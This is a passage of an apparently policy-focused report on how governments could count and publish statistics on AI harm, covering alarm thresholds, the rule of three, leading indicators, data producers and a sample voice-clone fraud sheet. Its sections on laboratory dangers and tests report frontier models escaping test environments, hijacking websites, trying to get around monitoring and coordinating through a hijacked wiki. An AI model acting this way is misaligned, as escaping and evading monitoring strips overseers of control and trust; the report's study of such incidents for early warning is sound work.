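Counting incidents over three months instead of one catches more doublings with fewer false alarms. A category that normally has 12 incidents a quarter would have 24 if its rate doubled. With an alarm at 23, at least one of 14 categories would raise a false alarm in about 4% of quarters, and the alarm would catch 61% of doublings in their first full quarter. The monthly alarm at 11 would catch only 46% within three months. However, the office has to wait for the quarter to end before it can use the quarterly count.

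Using both alarms is probably best. A monthly alarm at eight could prompt one analyst to read the new entries, remove duplicates and check whether the harm is real. That might take a day or two, so eight or nine false alarms a year would add little work. Ministers would get a call only if the quarterly alarm went off or the analyst found something worrying. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI companies, where automatic monitors can produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them all.

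An alarm doesn't show whether use, harm per use or press interest has grown, so the analyst would also need exposure data and knowledge of news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues think their four trajectories could in principle reveal worsening harms before they become widespread, but say current data are too poor to expect this in practice.

### Harms that have not happened yet

A count of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If a harm has a chance *p* of happening each time people use a system, the chance that it never happens in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the risk:

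**highest plausible risk ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 10,000 payments in a trial and none goes to a thief. The true risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the company then lets the agent make 50 million payments a year, up to 15,000 of them could go to thieves, even though the trial found none.

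The limit is higher still if some events go unrecorded. If the company would notice only one theft in five, the limit becomes 15 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is doubtful if thieves start targeting the agent once it handles more money.

Under the rule, ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, which is almost no reassurance. Even that limit would apply only if AI had stayed the same, and AI systems were far weaker for most of the past ten years.

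One event in a year is still compatible with a true average of anything from one every 40 years to five or six a year. A count of one therefore cannot settle disagreements like the one over the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off, while other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour.

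Incident counts are most useful for harms that are common and grow gradually, such as voice-cloning fraud or fake sexual images, because these produce enough cases to show a trend while there is still time to limit it. Counts are of little use for new kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues say their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm, and Sidhu and colleagues list finding early signs of new kinds of failure among the field's open problems. Governments also can't rely on counts when the first event could be a catastrophe, because a trend takes more than one event to appear.

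### Dangers inside laboratories

Even frequent events can't warn the public if they happen inside companies. In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the most advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In recent months, the models had escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitoring, among other things. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

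That is probably more incidents than AIM had listed in its entire history, although the two figures measure different things. Most of the companies' incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, some were failed attempts, and some occurred in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a larger number of incidents may only mean more testing, so the count needs to be compared with the number of tests run.

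OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. According to Mills, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had extra safeguards and better-behaved models. The company could act on the warning because it had both the information and the power to stop the training. But a statistics office could hardly have foreseen the pause from news reports, because many of the incidents were not yet public.

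Companies also choose when to disclose. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, one of OpenAI's models took over a wiki page and turned it into a message board for AI agents. The company kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had also communicated through a message board. Had OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident sooner, outsiders could have compared the two events and looked for a pattern. OpenAI is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents.

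Disclosures can also come in waves. In August 2026, Meta revealed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company made a configuration error. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) lists this among several recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models may have become more dangerous that summer, but companies may also have searched their records more thoroughly, or found it easier to admit a problem once a rival had done so. Any of these would raise the number of publicly reported incidents.

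To get an earlier warning, a government would need regular figures from inside the companies, including the number of tests and number of incidents of each type. Reports of individual serious incidents, which some laws now require, would leave out most of the minor events that might come first.

### Signs that might come earlier

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the harm does. Three candidates for AI are near misses, tests of models, and how much freedom people give AI systems.

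Near misses are the most established form of early warning. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. For an AI agent, a near miss might be a payment to the wrong account that a clerk stopped. A rise in such payments would show a problem before anyone lost money, provided clerks reported a steady share of them. AIM's hazards are a poor substitute because many are not near misses.

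Automatic monitoring won't find all the near misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies should therefore make it easy for staff and customers to report problems, even if they have good detection software.

Tests of models can give even earlier warning because they can be run before release. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. This figure has a known denominator, unlike almost every figure in the news databases. If the next model tried to escape in 3% of such runs, 1,000 runs of each model would show about 15 attempts by Opus 5.5 and 30 by its successor, which would be reasonable evidence of a real increase. The test would have to stay the same, because a harder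 task or a longer time limit could change the rate by itself.

Tests can still miss dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. When staff began using it, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and developed new tests. Limited internal use gave better warning than the tests, but only because someone was watching closely. Tests also measure only how a model behaves under particular conditions, not how many people will use it for harm.

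How much freedom people give AI may be the most useful indicator for governments, since surveys can measure it across the whole economy. If the share of firms that let AI make payments or decisions without approval rose from 2% to 10%, more mistakes would reach customers before anyone noticed them. The rise would show which industries needed closer attention, though not that harm was certain. A yearly survey might be too slow, so a statistics office could ask large firms about this every quarter.

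All these indicators need checking against actual harm, as Google Flu Trends showed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu from internet searches, days before official figures based on doctors' reports came out. It largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about twice the official figures, possibly because news about flu had led healthy people to search for it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that three-week-old official figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates, and that combining search data with official figures worked better than using either alone.

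Health officials could discover the error because they had kept counting patients. A yearly survey of victims could provide the same check for AI fraud. If news reports doubled but the survey found no increase in victims, the office would know to trust the news less the following year. For dangerous behaviour inside laboratories, inspectors could compare a random sample of test logs with what the company had reported.

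## Choosing who collects the data and how it is published

A government can give the job of counting AI harm to its national statistics office, a regulator, an international body such as the OECD, or an independent database such as AIID. Each can get information that the others can't, so the government has to decide how to divide the work among them.

### Four possible producers

| | Power to demand answers | Independence | Speed | Skill | Cost |
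|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Can make some surveys compulsory | Protected by law, but the government sets its budget | Weeks to years | Sampling and confidentiality | High, because surveys need large samples |
| Regulator | Can demand named cases from the companies its law covers | Has a stake in the result | Days, for serious incidents | Knows the industry | Moderate, because companies do much of the work |
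| OECD | None over companies | Free of any one government, but needs its members' agreement | Days for AIM, years for standards | Definitions and comparisons | Low for each country |
| Independent database | None | Free of governments, but needs donors and volunteers | Days to years | Knows AI incidents well | Lowest |

Statistics offices don't always use their legal power to require answers. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* states that the survey is voluntary. This weakness is tolerable when the subject is AI use, but a firm that has harmed its customers has much more reason not to respond. The European Union (2026) takes a firmer approach to household surveys on information technology, with a regulation that specifies what member states must collect and from which age groups.

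Legal independence also has limits. The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" dictated the wording of a survey question, although the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics leave such wording to statisticians. Regulators have a conflict of interest when they count incidents, because a low count suggests that their rules are working and a high count helps them ask for a bigger budget.

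The OECD can be slow when countries have to agree. It set up its expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, and the reporting framework by Perset and colleagues was approved in December 2024. Two years later, the public form for testing the framework still hadn't opened.

Technical agencies know more about AI than statistics offices do, but they collect the data they need for their own work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sets out plans by two US government bodies for guidance on responding to AI incidents. The part on misuse and malfunction focuses on national security and public safety. A scam that uses a cloned voice to take €4,000 from a retired couple could easily fall outside that focus, but fraud statistics have to include it.

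Independent databases are the best value. For the price of one large survey, a government could probably pay several more AIID editors, who would find cases that no company had reported. But this would not give it a random sample or a way to make anyone answer. It should also fund the editors for several years at a time, so that they can record cases that embarrass ministers without worrying about their next grant.

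It makes sense for the statistics office to survey AI use and common harms, regulators to collect named serious incidents, the OECD to maintain the definitions, and the groups that run independent databases to look for new kinds of harm. The statistics office should publish the combined figures because it has the least to gain from a high or low number.

### Confidential answers and named cases

The UN principles say offices must use individual data "exclusively for statistical purposes", so an office can't pass a firm's answers to the police, the tax authority or an AI regulator. The Census Bureau won't even release a list of the companies that responded.

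Suppose a bank tells the statistics office that cloned voices fooled its staff 400 times last year, after the bank switched off a security check to save money. The office must refuse to tell the regulator which bank it was, even though the regulator would want to know and the bank's customers would be safer if the regulator knew.

Sharing firms' answers with the regulator would ruin the survey, even though the refusal looks indefensible in that one case. If 100 firms admitted such incidents and the regulator used their answers to fine ten of them, perhaps only 20 would admit any the following year. The official figures would then show an 80% fall in the number of firms with incidents, and the regulator could no longer tell whether the problem was getting worse.

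A regulator can safely send its named cases to a statistics office, because the principles let these offices use administrative records. The office can match the cases with survey answers and publish totals, but it must not send the matched records back.

Even if a survey answer reveals a continuing danger to life, the statistical office can't forward it. But the office can use the questionnaire to tell firms that they are legally required to report serious incidents, and include a link to the regulator's form. It can also publish totals by industry quickly, so that inspectors know where to look.

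When an industry has only a few companies, a published total can reveal one company's figures to another. If two developers have 40 incidents between them, the one that had 15 can work out that the other had 25. Statistics offices normally withhold such totals, so they could publish very little about the few companies that build the most advanced models. Regulators should publish those figures instead, under a law that lets them name the companies.

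### The workplace-injury model

In the United States, the same workplace-injury records are used for both enforcement and statistics. Under a 1970 law, employers must record injuries that meet national criteria, such as needing more than first aid. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), can inspect these records and requires employers in certain industries to submit them.

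The Bureau of Labor Statistics separately runs the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses with state agencies. Employers in the sample must respond, using the records that OSHA requires them to keep. The Bureau uses the answers only for statistics, so an inspector who wants a particular factory's records has to get them from the factory.

The shared rules make the national figures consistent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that workers' compensation claims would not produce consistent figures, because each state has its own criteria for paying them.

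The survey also asks for the total hours that employees worked, so the harm and the exposure come from the same employer:

**injuries per 100 full-time workers = injuries ÷ hours worked × 200,000**

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A factory with six injuries and 400,000 hours worked has a rate of 3. For AI, a lender could report wrongful refusals together with the number of applications its model decided, so researchers would not have to guess the denominator.

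Even so, the injury figures are too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that Washington State found the survey captured around 70% of eligible compensation claims. That figure leaves out workers who never claimed compensation, so the true undercount there may be larger. Safety+Health's *Not adding up?* reports that the majority staff of a congressional committee claimed in 2008 that as many as 69% of injuries and illnesses might go uncounted. For every 100 injuries in the official figures, the Washington estimate implies about 143 real ones and the committee staff's estimate as many as 323.

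Congress has funded research on the problem since 2009, but the Bureau's early studies confirmed an undercount without establishing its size, according to *An update on SOII undercount research activities*. *BLS Research Into Completeness of Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* found no single dominant cause, though it reports that the survey is less likely to capture injuries that happen late in the reporting cycle. Some employers also misunderstand the recording rules. Some of the contributing factors lie in OSHA's recordkeeping, which the Bureau has no authority to change.

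A country that copied this model for AI should therefore give its statistics office a say in what companies have to record. It should also expect companies to leave things out of their records, because inspectors can read the records even if the survey answers are confidential.

Asking the people who were harmed is a useful check. In a large pilot, the Bureau found that workers could report their own injuries, though in less detail and less accurately than employers. Victims of AI fraud could probably report their own losses too, with similar limits.

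### What international bodies have decided

International bodies decided very little about measuring AI in 2025 and 2026. None of the decisions described here sets a standard for counting incidents.

The UN Statistical Commission, where countries agree on global statistical standards, met in March 2026. Its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) contains no decision on measuring AI use or AI incidents. The Commission did support a new group, hosted by Rwanda's statistics office, on preparing official statistics for use with AI ("AI-readiness"). When European statistics chiefs met in Luxembourg that February, they similarly discussed how to use AI in their own work, according to Statistics Poland.

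Two of the Commission's other decisions could help indirectly. It endorsed a model survey on discrimination, and countries could add a question about whether software made the decision a respondent is reporting. It also endorsed a common framework for disaster statistics, which shows that countries can agree on how to count harm.

The most practical work is on household surveys, where an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, has been working out how to ask people about AI. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI) through household surveys* (2025) proposes a common definition and recommends asking only about conscious use. According to *Update on ITU statistics work* (Magpantay, 2025), the group accepted the recommendations and encouraged countries to test their questions in interviews. Asking only about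 conscious use is reasonable, but it won't cover people who were refused a loan by a bank that didn't tell them it had used a model.

The UN's recommended core list of more than 50 information technology indicators does not yet include these questions. ITU's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that the agencies responsible for the list have identified AI as one of its gaps, and that a General Assembly resolution gives them a mandate to review the list. According to Magpantay's slides, they planned to report to the Statistical Commission in 2027. The provisional agenda for the Commission's February 2027 session lists a report from the Rwandan-hosted group but none from these agencies, though the review could come up under another item.

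The OECD's work on incidents has come from its digital-policy committees and the Global Partnership on AI. Its statistical committee seems not to have published any decision on AI measurement. In February 2026 the OECD launched an AI index that combines indicators of countries' AI capabilities and their progress in following the OECD's AI recommendation (OECD, 2026). A country could do well on both and still have a lot of AI fraud.

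The G7 has concentrated on encouraging adoption and comparing companies' safety practices:

- In December 2025, the G7 (2025) welcomed a plan to help smaller firms adopt AI, but set no standard for measuring whether they had.
- In May 2026, the G7 (2026) said it would start discussions on making AI risk assessments more comparable. It also praised a revised framework under which AI companies report on how they manage risk.
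- At their Evian summit, G7 leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to the G7 Research Group. Common tests could provide comparable warning signs, but they wouldn't count harm.

The G20 has done even less. The chair's statement from the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) mentions deepfakes and fraudulent schemes but contains no commitment to measure them. According to the U.S. Treasury, the finance ministers' priorities in 2026, under the American presidency, included productivity growth and digital assets but not AI measurement.

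Countries that want figures soon will have to start without a global standard. They should still borrow the OECD's definition and reporting criteria where they can, because Perset and colleagues are probably right that aligning national systems after they exist would be costly.

### Rules for publication

Statistical offices should publish how far off their AI figures might be. They usually give a margin of error for sampling, but for AI harm the undercount is often much larger. Suppose a survey finds 10,000 cases with a margin of 1,000, and a check suggests that half of all victims don't mention what happened to them. Publishing only "9,000 to 11,000" would be misleading, because the true number could be about 20,000. The office should publish both the measured figure and a corrected range, and explain the reason for the correction.

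Charts should mark a change in method with a gap or a vertical line, because many readers will never open the methodology document. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) guide *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* also calls for advance notice of major revisions and changes in method. If the OECD had announced when AIM began using its extra labels for news stories, researchers would know which months they could compare.

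The office will have to revise its counts as late reports arrive, so it should schedule the revisions. It might publish a first count two months after each quarter ends, revise it after a year and make it final after three years. If first counts have typically grown by half within a year, the office should publish a first count of 60 alongside an expected revised count of 90. Otherwise, incidents will nearly always appear to have fallen in the latest quarter.

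The office should announce its release dates a year ahead, so that a minister can't hold back bad figures until after an election. The CARICOM guide recommends that all users get the figures at the same time, and that the office limit and publicise any early access. It also says that statistical releases shouldn't recommend policies. For example, an office can report that fraud rose by 30%, but it shouldn't argue for a new law.

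Fixed release dates could delay an urgent warning. If an analyst finds a dangerous new scam in April and the next release is in July, the office should immediately publish an alert to everyone and label it as preliminary. If the office told only the ministry, the government would have three months to decide whether the public should know.

The hardest rule to enforce is that nobody should try to change the figure without changing what it measures. Suppose a ministry promises to halve AI fraud in a year when banks record 1,000 impersonation scams and label 300 of them as AI. The next year banks again record 1,000, but they label only 150 as AI and put another 150 under "method unknown". The ministry has met its target even though just as many people have lost money.

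Publishing the total for all impersonation scams would expose this trick. The office should also use at least one source that the companies and the ministry don't control, such as a survey of victims, and check a random sample of the companies' records. Governments shouldn't reward companies for filing few incident reports, because the easiest way to earn the reward is to stop looking for incidents.

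### A sample sheet for voice-clone fraud

The sheet below is for an invented country with 50 million adults. It covers 2027, and the office would release it on 9 March 2028 and revise it a year later. "High" confidence means the figure is probably within 20% of the truth, "medium" means it could be wrong by half, and "low" means it could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

| Line | Figure | Source | Confidence | Decision it could inform |
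|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who lost money to a phone impersonation scam | 500,000, give or take 70,000 | Survey of 20,000 adults | Medium | How much to spend on prevention |
| Those who heard a cloned voice | 100,000 to 300,000 | Same survey | Low | Whether cloned voices need separate rules |
| Adults who received a scam call of this kind | 6 million | Same survey | Low, as people forget calls that failed | Whether phone companies should block more calls |
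| Losses that victims reported to banks | €260 million | Records that banks must keep | High for reported losses | Whether banks should refund victims |
| Suspicious payments that banks stopped | 90,000 | Same records | Medium, as some were genuine | Whether to require more checks |
| Complaints to the police | 25,000 | Police records | High for complaints, low for fraud | Whether to make complaining easier |
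| Separate cases in the news | 14 | AIM and AIID, without duplicates | Low | Which new tricks to warn people about |
| Scams traced to a particular voice-cloning product | No data | None | None | Which companies to investigate |

The survey found 200 victims. Forty said the voice was a clone and another 80 didn't know, which gives the range of 100,000 to 300,000 before sampling error.

With about 200 victims in each year's sample, the office couldn't distinguish a change of less than about 20% from chance. To detect a 10% change, it would need to survey nearly four times as many people. A minister who plans to judge a new law by this sheet should know this before the law takes effect.

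Existing surveys could supply some of these lines. The ITU (2025) held a session on measuring cybercrime in household surveys, and the EU already has a regular household survey on technology. But the EU regulation only requires the survey to cover people aged 16 to 74, and countries can choose whether to include older people. A fraud survey with the same limit would miss an 80-year-old who sent her savings to a scammer posing as her grandson.

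The sheet gives losses in euros because severity ratings can mislead. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson describes a scale that rates a loss below $10,000 as "negligible" and one above $100 million as "severe". If the average victim lost €800, each fraud would count as negligible, but the total loss of €400 million would count as severe.

The line with no data should stay on the sheet every year. The police may have the recordings, and the companies that sell voice-cloning tools may be able to recognise their own output, but somebody has to ask them to check the recordings for that output.
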